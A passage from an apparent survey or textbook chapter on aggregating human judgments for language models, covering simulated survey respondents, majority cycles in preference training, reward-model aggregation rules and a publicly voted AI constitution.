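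In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of people giving each answer without training on any survey answers. For each question, their method builds demographic groups, generates several perspectives for each group, and averages the resulting answers. On three of four models, its estimates were closer to GlobalOpinionQA's figures than those of Cao and colleagues' 2025 method, which trains on the survey distributions. But *Demographic Pluralism* generates new perspectives for every question, so no simulated person answers more than one.

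The method's own data also lack joint distributions. Public statistics usually give the shares for age, education and religion separately, so Wu and colleagues multiply them to estimate the size of each combined group, as if the characteristics were independent. They then use a language model to remove implausible combinations, but acknowledge that this does not recover the true sizes.

### Correlations between questions

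In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that matches the share of a group choosing each answer also matches how answers to different questions are related. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare two ways of making a model answer like a particular group. Persona prompting means telling the model to respond as a member of the group. Fine-tuning means training it further on text by members of the group, in this case posts from Reddit forums such as one where people ask Germans questions.

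They used ten subgroups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. For every subgroup and question, they drew 500 answers from each version of the model.

Fine-tuning matched the survey shares more closely than the unmodified model did for all ten subgroups, and more closely than persona prompting did for eight of them. Persona prompting improved on the unmodified model for every subgroup except liberals, but it made answers less varied, often reducing a group to one stereotypical response. Fine-tuning often exaggerated disagreement within groups instead.

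To compare relationships between questions, Williams and colleagues calculated each subgroup's average answer to each question. They excluded 18 questions whose options have no order, because those answers can't be averaged. For every pair of remaining questions, they calculated a correlation, which measures how closely the two averages rose and fell together across the ten subgroups. They then scored how well the models matched humans on which pairs had relatively high or low correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They also measured the typical error in the models' correlations. They repeated the comparison after grouping the questions into 12 topics.

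| | Pattern, by question | Error, by question | Pattern, by topic | Error, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human averages shuffled at random | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| One half of the human data against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better than fine-tuning, although fine-tuning matched the survey's shares on individual questions more closely. Both methods were far from the human correlations, with typical errors above 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.

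The comparison is limited because both versions used Phi-3 Mini, a compact model, and larger ones might do better. More importantly, the correlations are between averages for ten groups, and patterns in averages can differ from patterns among individuals. For example, half of one group might accept only p and the other half only q, while in a second group 10% accept only p, 10% accept only q, and the rest accept neither. Support for each statement is higher in the first group, so the averages rise together, even though nobody accepts both. Williams and colleagues had to use averages because they drew every answer separately, which left no simulated individuals to study. They suggest letting a model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer based partly on earlier ones.

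Even correlations between people's answers would miss some contradictions, because they cover two questions at a time and contradictory majorities need three. Suppose a town votes on three projects but can afford only two. In one population, a quarter of people approve all three projects, and another quarter approve only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter only the third. In another population, a quarter approve none, and a quarter approve each of the three possible pairs. Every project has 50% support in both populations, and the joint distribution of answers for any two projects is also the same. But a quarter of the first population approve more than the town can afford, while nobody in the second does. Detecting this difference requires looking at each person's answers to all three questions together.

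### Simulating whole respondents

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, compare sets of answers in this way. Their method, FR-LLM, uses two language models and combines the results:

1. A marginal model learns from one question at a time. It estimates how often people of a given background choose each answer.
2. A respondent model learns from complete questionnaires. It receives a person's earlier answers before predicting the next one, with the questions in random order, and then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated respondent.
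3. A calculation changes how often each generated questionnaire appears in the final sample, until the share of each answer matches the marginal model's estimate.

The third step never alters an answer within a questionnaire, so it can't make a consistent questionnaire contradictory. In the farming example, it could recover the original population, because the 30/40/30 split is the only mixture of consistent positions that gives 70% support for p, 60% for q and 30% for r. When questions are less tightly linked, many mixtures fit the same percentages, and the respondent model's mistakes about which answers go together can remain.

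Huang and colleagues tested the method on an international survey of teachers' confidence in their own abilities and on a European survey of values. The table shows the results of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters for teachers in countries that were not in the training data. Lower figures are better. The second column compares complete sets of answers to related questions.

| Method | Error on single questions | Error on sets of answers |
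|---|---|---|
| No training on surveys | 0.069 | 0.309 |
| Training on separate questions | 0.012 | 0.150 |
| Answering in a fixed sequence | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| FR-LLM | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Training on separate questions did as well as FR-LLM on single answers, but its error on sets of answers was more than eleven times as large. Answering in sequence mostly corrected this, but it made single answers less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons across both surveys and two base models. FR-LLM had the lowest error on sets of answers in all 12, though its advantage was often smaller when the questions were also new.

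FR-LLM needs complete questionnaires from real people, but it doesn't always need many. With 1,000 training respondents from the European survey, its error on sets of answers was 0.022, roughly half the 0.042 from training on separate questions. The questions in each set were designed to measure the same attitude, such as a teacher's confidence, so the results don't show whether FR-LLM would handle premises and conclusions equally well.

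### Simulated people who are too consistent

People's answers to questions about the same attitude tend to be correlated, and models that draw each answer separately underestimate this correlation. On unrelated political issues, simulated people's answers are often too strongly correlated. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys, then compared the simulated answers with the human ones. The table shows results from one survey, with the human value set to 1.

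| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Across all three surveys and models, the models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers. Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately, but their answers were still correlated because they all depended on the same party label. GPT-6.1-Sol gave the most uniform answers. It answered all of a simulated person's questions in one request, so both the format and the model may have contributed.

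Adding randomness reduces the correlations but makes each simulated person unreliable. When real respondents to one survey answered the same questions again ten days later, they changed sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen's simulated people changed sides 14.9% to 18.1% of the time when Bang and colleagues used common remedies such as telling the model to avoid following the party line.

Their method gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party, including in values, interest in politics and deviations from the party line on particular issues. This brought the correlations closer to the human ones than other methods could at a similar level of reliability. The remaining errors were larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

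Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, also found overly uniform answers when they gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of how well the answers reproduced the survey's structure. A statistical formula that used no language model, and joined the separate answer distributions using correlations from other respondents, scored 0.82. The same employees' real answers scored 0.89.

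Simulated respondents whose views are too consistent could hide a discursive dilemma. If the real public resembled the first farming population, a simulation that overstated the correlation between views on p and q would look more like the second, whose majorities are consistent. None of these studies tested for this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about using simulated respondents to check whether a population's majority answers are consistent with one another.

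### Whether a model's answers describe one population

When a model answers several questions in sequence, the order should not affect how common each combination of answers is. Betz and Richardson's tennis models broke this rule. Wu and Xiao applied the rule to real survey questions using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer.

In one case, Wu and Xiao started with the real share of people who owned investments outside retirement accounts. For investors and non-investors separately, the model estimated the chance of having credit-card debt, then the chance of having a car loan given the answer about debt. Wu and Xiao multiplied these probabilities to get the share of the population with each combination of answers, then repeated the process with the last two questions in reverse order. The two resulting populations differed by 8.8%, meaning that 8.8% of one population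 would have to move to other combinations of answers to match the other. In another case, about race relations, the difference was 11.9%.

At least one order must therefore be wrong by at least half the difference, or about 4.4% and 6.0%, whatever the real population is like. This means a developer can use the test without linked human answers. But a model that ignores the first answer when predicting the second will also pass, because the order then makes no difference, and in the race relations case this produced an error of 23.1%.

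Using earlier answers didn't reliably help either. In the same case, the error was 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other, both worse than predicting the answers separately. Some relationships between answers were too strong and others too weak, so a general instruction to be more consistent or more varied would correct some and worsen others. Wu and Xiao tested one version of one model on selected questions and compared orders in only two cases, so their results do not show how common these failures are.

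### Real people are only loosely consistent

It may seem unfair to expect a model to be more consistent than the people it imitates. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs are only weakly connected, and that consistent ideologies are found mainly among the politically engaged. If so, a model that combines opinions in unusual ways might represent the public realistically.

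But Converse meant a different kind of consistency, in which beliefs are connected if, for example, knowing someone's view on taxes helps predict their view on veterans' care. A person who wants low taxes and generous care may depart from an ideological pattern, but the two views do not contradict each other. The same is true of the 40% of the farming population who accept p and reject q. List's work on correlated judgments implies that weak connections between people's beliefs make contradictory majorities more likely.

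Bang and colleagues also cite work by Achen, and by Ansolabehere and others, that attributes part of the instability in people's answers to measurement error in the surveys. The respondents who changed sides only 8.1% of the time in ten days evidently had fairly stable views. A model that drew a new answer to p each time, with a 70% chance of yes, would change sides in 42% of pairs of answers. The figures aren't directly comparable because the questions are different, but the model's variation has no counterpart in the farming population, where each person has a settled view.

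Some people contradict themselves on linked questions. A model built to simulate the public should contradict itself on the same questions and about as often, so the right benchmark is the contradiction rate in records that link each person's answers, not zero. Contradictions are harder to justify in a model that gives advice, because its users need answers that can all be true together.

### When single answers are enough

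Many users ask only one question. Someone who just wants to know whether factory farming causes severe suffering will never see how the model answers q and r, so only the quality of that one answer matters to them. Single-question scores also suit someone who wants to predict the result of one poll question.

The problem appears as soon as a user asks for reasons. If a model says that factory farming is not wrong, the user will naturally ask whether it causes suffering and whether that suffering matters. A model that always gives the majority answer contradicts itself once it has answered all three questions. A model that draws each answer separately can contradict itself after two, by accepting r and then rejecting p, which happens in 9% of cases. A model that takes its earlier answers into account can avoid this within one conversation, but Wu and Xiao's results suggest that its positions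 may then depend on which question came first.

Software agents, which use a model to carry out tasks, can combine the model's answers without any user seeing them. Suppose an agent that buys food for a canteen has instructions to follow public opinion. It will buy from factory farms if it queries the model about r, but not if it queries the model about p and q and draws the conclusion.

Huang and colleagues tested a decision of this kind with a small consumer survey. Each method simulated how often people bought small treats and how much they had last spent, then used both answers to choose a price and a quantity to stock. Judged against 97 real respondents, FR-LLM's choices earned the highest estimated profit. A model without survey training overestimated demand and would have left about 880 unsold items per 1,000 potential customers. However, FR-LLM's advantage over answering in sequence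 was small enough to be due to chance, so the test is only weak evidence that its better combinations of answers led to better decisions.

In the debt example, an agent assessing financial vulnerability might need to know how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. In Wu and Xiao's data the true share was 28.0%, but the model's sequential answers implied 16.1%, so the agent would miss more than four in ten of those people. Part of the gap came from a 10-point error in the share with car loans, but correcting that share alone would not determine how many of those borrowers also had credit-card debt.

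## Preference training: when majorities rank answers in a circle

Surveys are not the usual way to bring people's judgments into a chatbot. Developers more often show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the main one that leading AI companies use to align their models with human values. It has three steps:

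1. People known as annotators compare pairs of responses and choose the better one in each pair.
2. The developer trains a *reward model*, which gives every response a single score, to predict these choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a predicted share of people who prefer A:

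share preferring A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 0.69 for A predicts that two thirds prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable, so it counts their disagreements as random error around one shared judgment. If annotators' judgments really differ, fitting the scores amounts to choosing a rule for aggregating them.

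### A cycle among three responses

Suppose a user asks whether factory farming is wrong. The chatbot could give a verdict (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). Three equal-sized groups of annotators each rank these responses in a different order.

| Group's view | Ranking, best first | A better than B? | B better than C? | C better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should answer directly | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
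| Chatbots should inform people without taking sides | B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots should avoid moral questions, but commit themselves if they do answer | C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share saying yes | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In a *Condorcet cycle*, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which would make A's score higher than itself.

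The cycle is also a discursive dilemma. The three statements at the top of the table form a minimally inconsistent set, and each annotator accepts two of them. Each tennis author did the same with "taller than" in place of "better than". All three statements would be true if they only described what most annotators prefer. They conflict as claims about which response is better, which is how a reward model has to use them.

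If annotators compare each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores. At the best fit, each response's predicted win shares against its two rivals must add up to the same total as its actual shares. Here each response wins two thirds of comparisons against one rival and one third against the other, a total of 1, and equal scores give the same total by predicting a half against each. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-thirds majority. Training the language model on these equal scores leaves it giving the three responses in the same proportions relative to each other as before.

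*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle like this to show that the fitted scores depend on which pairs the data contain. For example, if annotators compared A with B and B with C, but never C with A, the fit would put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It would then predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, although only a third do.

### When scores can represent the majorities

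Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. "Represent" here means only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. The scores don't have to predict the size of the majority.

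The argument just given about A's score proves half of the result. The other half holds because majorities without a cycle put the responses in a single order, and a developer can assign scores that follow that order.

Liu and colleagues also show that looking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

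How likely is a cycle? With three responses there are six possible rankings, and by Liu and colleagues' simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among them produce one. The chance rises quickly as the number of responses grows. They prove that with n responses and at least three annotators, it is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Each annotator must have a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of everyone else's.

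If three annotators rank responses at random, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. With three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is above 99%.

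The theorem also covers rankings that are not completely random. In the Luce model, each response has a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later choice the same way from the remaining responses. The theorem holds for this model if the weights stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

Unlike the cycle in the table, the theorem's cycles arise because a fixed number of annotators judge ever more responses. Under the Luce model, the expected share of people who prefer A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the weights differ, the response with the larger weight is expected to win each pair, so the expected majorities never form a cycle. For any given set of responses, enough additional annotators would therefore almost certainly remove the theorem's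 cycles. They would not remove the cycle among the three groups, because it exists in the population itself. So the theorem is stronger evidence about small annotation samples than about public opinion.

Real preferences may also have more structure than the model allows. For example, if responses differed only in length, and every annotator preferred responses closer to their own ideal length, majority preferences could not form a cycle.

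A cycle among poor responses may not matter if some other response beats them all. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but majorities of 51% to 53% prefer a fourth to each of them. They call the fourth a Condorcet winning response and prove that the chance of having one falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the chance falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. They acknowledge that annotators in practice usually rank only a few responses, and that developers stop before training reaches the limit their theory describes.

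### What standard training chooses

When a reward model can't match every majority, the fitting method determines which ones it contradicts. Halpern and colleagues describe a result that Anderson and colleagues published in 2009. If the data contain unlimited comparisons and each response can receive any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

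This rule can overrule a majority even without a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

C beats both rivals, but A has the highest average, so standard training favours A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population with these preferences and found that standard training gave A's counterpart a probability close to 1.

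Answer A is a reasonable compromise, since all five annotators rank it first or second, while two rank C last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and that critics think this can reward blandness.

The effect of B is harder to justify. All five annotators rank B immediately below A, so B could be a slightly worse paraphrase of A. Without B, C beats A by three votes to two, so adding a paraphrase that nobody prefers to the original changes the winner. This weakness matters for reward models because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia and colleagues that reduces the problem by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, though the developer has to decide how to measure resemblance.

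If developers replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training, as many do, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, C wins two contests and A wins one, so C now comes first. In the three-group cycle, each response wins one contest, so all three still tie.

Reward models have another weakness because they must score responses they have never seen, usually by scoring features that responses share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen when a better fit to the other comparisons outweighs the error on the unanimous one.

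When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the outcome can depend heavily on the aggregation rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Chooses the highest average support against the other options | C |
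| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then counts again | A |
| Ranked pairs | Breaks the cycle by dropping its narrowest majority | B |

Three established rules thus choose three different winners from the same votes. Standard training would favour C, which wins 54.3% of its comparisons on average, compared with 52.2% for B, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. A small difference in scores can have a large effect on the trained model. If training multiplies score differences by fifty, a lead of 0.1 makes a response about 148 times more likely relative to its rival than it was before.

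Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem has no perfect solution. With three or more options, any rule that meets four conditions makes one person a dictator. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the rule must accept every combination of rankings, always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and decide between A and B using only people's preferences between A and B. The last condition is the counterpart of issuewise independence in Dietrich and List's theorem. Borda scores violate it, as the paraphrase example shows.

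### Mixing the responses

A developer can avoid scores by training directly on the shares of people who prefer one response to another. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, in which two copies of a language model compete to produce the response that annotators are more likely to prefer. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither copy can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

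In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. A model that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C, because two thirds of annotators prefer C to A. The mixed policy can't lose in this way. Against a rival that always gives A, it produces A a third of the time and ties, produces B a third of the time and wins one third of the annotators, and produces C a third of the time and wins two thirds. Its average is

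(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2.

By symmetry, the result is the same against B and C, so no rival can win more than half the comparisons.

With unequal majorities, the proportions change. In the 23-voter example, the equilibrium policy produces A 3/11 of the time, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Standard training would favour C, the answer the equilibrium policy produces least often.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium policy mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others. They regard this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the amount of mixing does not depend on the size of the minorities. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the policy always gives that response, even though 49% prefer the other. In the 23-voter example, B is the first choice of 39% of voters but appears 64% of the time, while C is the first choice of 26% and appears 9%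 of the time. Liu and colleagues also give an example with a cycle of four responses, one of which the policy never produces.

Halpern and colleagues report a different argument for the equilibrium policy, based on people's overall satisfaction. Annotators' choices don't reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another, so any rule might miss the response with the highest average value. Distortion compares the best possible average with the average a rule achieves in the worst case. The parameter η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. When η is large, the distortion of the equilibrium policy is at most about η/2, and no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee less. The distortion of standard training, without the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, is at least about η and could grow in proportion to η².

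Mixing treats the three groups more evenly than always choosing A, which would give one group its favourite response every time and another its least favourite. Over many conversations, each group gets its first, second and third choices equally often. But each user still receives one response, and whichever it is, two thirds of the annotators would prefer the same alternative. Two people who ask the same question may also get different responses, one a verdict and the other a refusal. Mixing does not settle whether the chatbot should give a verdict.

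A developer could instead train several reward models, as Halpern and colleagues proposed in 2025. Their method selects a small set of models whose combined choices match the annotators' percentages. For the cycle, three equally weighted reward models would be enough, one for each group's ranking. Each would have consistent scores, so a chatbot that used the same one throughout a conversation would keep to one group's view. Halpern and colleagues also mention other uses for the set, such as showing the user several responses or letting the user choose a viewpoint. Unlike a random choice, these options make the disagreement visible.

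### Looking for cycles in annotation data

Finding a cycle in real data requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with several annotators comparing each possible pair. The data must also identify who made each choice, so that researchers can exclude annotators whose own preferences are circular. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets with several annotators per item seldom keep each person's labels. In PRISM, a well-known dataset, each conversation has only one participant, so the data can't show how two people would judge the same responses.

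Small panels can also misjudge which response the majority prefers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes three annotators per item as typical, and reports that when the researchers collected many more labels, annotators often disagreed about answers to open-ended questions. If 60% of a population prefers one response, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer the other about 35% of the time. Some cycles in the panel results will therefore be due to sampling error, and the panels will miss some cycles that exist in the population.

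Data on graphic design come closer to what the test requires. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to judge images from four AI systems. Each panel judged 80 prompts for each of several criteria, such as typography and colour. Each designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and the researchers fitted a ranking to those choices. They found no circular choices by individual designers, so any cycle in a panel's majorities would come from combining people. They then checked whether the frequency of majority cycles and two measures of agreement differed from what random raters would produce. On all nine criteria, at least two of the three measures did, which suggests that the designers shared some preferences but disagreed considerably. Preferences about images may be a poor guide to preferences about moral answers.

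Cycles are common in some data from AI judges. *Close and Sort* (2026) used ten judges from JuStRank, a benchmark for AI systems that evaluate other models' responses. It grouped the evaluated models into sets of seven with similar ability. In the six strongest sets, 29.5% to 40.25% of the preference profiles contained a cycle. Each set had 400 profiles from ten judges and 40 blocks of questions, which suggests one profile per judge and block. If so, the cycles come from combining one judge's verdicts on different questions, not from disagreement between judges.

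*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for circular choices by a single language model. The model may use different consistent rankings on different occasions, and pooling its choices can then produce a cycle. This would be aggregation within one model, and it isn't evidence of how often disagreement among human annotators produces a cycle.

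Some developers remove cycles before training. The data pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for circular labels, then corrects or reduces the weight of those that contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense when the labels are mistakes, but if the cycle reflects real disagreement, the trusted model determines which majority is overruled, and the final dataset no longer shows the conflict. Other work, including *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), instead builds preference models that can represent cycles.

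### What separate comparisons leave out

Avoiding cycles on each prompt would not prevent contradictions between prompts. Suppose three prompts each ask about one of the farming statements p, q and r. Each prompt has one response that says yes and one that says no, and annotators prefer the response they agree with. Two responses can't form a cycle, so a reward model can represent every majority. Borda, Copeland and the Nash equilibrium all choose the majority answer on each prompt, so a language model trained fully by any of these methods would say yes to p, yes to q and no to r. Its answers would contradict each other even though Liu and colleagues' condition for a successful reward model would hold on every prompt.

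Percentages for separate pairs can also hide large differences between populations on a single prompt. In one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the other. A developer looking for a compromise would need to know which population provided the data.

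Asking each annotator for a little more information can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the kinds of preferences people have and how common each is. As with surveys, the extra information comes from knowing which answers belong to the same person.

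Even unlimited comparisons from one person may miss some of what that person values. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for priorities that concern several decisions together, such as fairness. In a version of their example, someone must divide two equally useful items between a relative and a stranger. They give 90% of the weight to equal shares and 10% to helping family.

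A developer asks who should get the first item. Equality favours giving it to whichever of the relative and the stranger won't get the second. The developer doesn't mention the second item, so the two possibilities cancel out and the small preference for family determines the answer. The same happens when the developer asks about the second item. A method that treats the answers as independent will learn to give both items to the relative. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.10, while an equal division is worth 0.95.

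More comparisons of this kind would not correct the error, because Flanigan and Si show that the answers fit any weight on equality below 100% equally well. Their proof assumes that people give equal consideration to every possible outcome of the other decisions. Someone who remembers giving the first item to the relative might choose the stranger for the second, which would reveal the concern for equality. The proof concerns one person's possible answers, and Flanigan and Si did not measure how often real annotators' answers fail to reveal their priorities in this way.

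Flanigan and Si say their findings are relevant to language models, where each prompt is a separate decision. An annotator might want a chatbot to treat comparable groups alike, for example by joking about both or neither. Whether a joke about one group is acceptable then depends on how the chatbot responds to a request about the other. A comparison of two responses to one prompt leaves that out. The same problem arises when people want a model's answers to be consistent, because whether "no" is an acceptable answer about r depends on what the model says about p and q. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state such priorities in words and using those statements to interpret the comparisons.

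## A constitution written by public vote: principles against verdicts

A developer can also ask people to state their priorities in words, and train a model on those statements. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The rules became a *constitution*, the written list of principles used in a training method called Constitutional AI. During training, a grader model selects which of two responses better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to produce responses like the ones it selects.

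### How the public chose the principles

The 1,002 participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but all had some familiarity with generative AI. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one short statement at a time and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

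*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed more than a majority to qualify. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement then received a score for *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with it by the same chance for the other group:

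score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74. A statement that 98% of group A and 73% of group B accept scores 0.715, even though its overall support is about 90% if group A is twice as large as group B. The rule thus gives a smaller group some protection against a larger one.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude. The lowest qualifying score, 0.723, therefore depended on the length of that document, not on a view about how much support a principle needs. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final public constitution had 75 principles.

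They trained one model on the public constitution and another on the staff's, keeping everything else the same. The last two rows of the table show Elo scores, which summarize how often human raters preferred each model in head-to-head comparisons.

| Test | Public constitution | Staff constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
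| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the same experiment, reports no significant difference. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

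On OpinionQA, however, the public model matched Americans' survey answers slightly less well than the staff model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give opinions, probably because of the principles about impartiality. The participants may have wanted this, since people can hold political opinions and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics. Following the public's principles and matching its survey answers are therefore different goals, even when both come from the same country.

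### Whether the constitution contradicts itself

Voting on statements one at a time can produce a discursive dilemma, in which the approved statements contradict one another, but there is no evidence that this happened with the public constitution. Huang and colleagues report no contradiction in it, and they describe no test for one.

The selection rule also made a contradiction much less likely than a bare-majority rule would have. To score 0.723, a statement needs at least 72.3% agreement in each group, because the other group's share cannot exceed 100%. The farming majorities of 70%, 60% and 70% would all have been too small.

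If every participant were consistent and voted on every statement, a contradiction would need at least seven qualifying statements. Each participant would have to not accept at least one statement in a contradictory set. Within each group, the shares of people who don't accept each statement would therefore add up to at least 100%, or 200 percentage points across the two groups. A qualifying statement can contribute at most about 30 points, when about 85% of each group accepts it, so six would contribute at most about 180.

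Each participant voted on only a few dozen statements, so the support for different principles came from different people, and nobody voted on the constitution as a whole. Suppose 98% of people accept each of the 75 principles, which is about the level of the most popular statement, and their votes on different principles are independent. Then only 22% accept all 75. If each principle has 90% support, fewer than one in a thousand people accept all 75, and perhaps nobody in a sample of this size would. Real votes are unlikely to be independent, so the true share could be much higher. But high agreement on every principle does not show that many people support the whole constitution.

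A more immediate problem is that principles can be consistent with one another and still favour different responses. For example, one rejected statement would have put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and another would have put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because the two groups disagreed about them. Under the final constitution, the model should nevertheless encourage the common good, respect the right to freedom and respect human autonomy. The constitution includes values from both sides but doesn't rank them, and the ranking was what people disagreed about. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they added principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

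When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the staff model told one. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." But other principles in the constitution favour helpful and creative responses, and one favours going along with the conversation "without filter". Participants voted on the principles, not on this request, so we don't know whether most of them would have wanted the refusal.

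### The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures

*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) defines two procedures that a group can use when its majorities conflict. In the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on the premises and infers the conclusion from those it accepted. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, each person individually reasons to a conclusion, and the group votes only on the conclusion.

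Porello's example is *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case. The law required the court to revise a trial if the police had coerced a confession and it had affected the outcome. Three of the nine justices voted in the same pattern as the three farming groups, so the two procedures would give opposite results for those three justices.

Here are the results for the farming population, where p is the claim that factory farming causes severe suffering, q is the claim that causing such suffering for cheaper food is wrong, and r is the claim that factory farming is wrong.

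| Procedure | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes (70% agree) | Yes (60% agree) | Yes, by inference (30% agree) |
| Conclusion-based | Open | Open | No (70% agree) |

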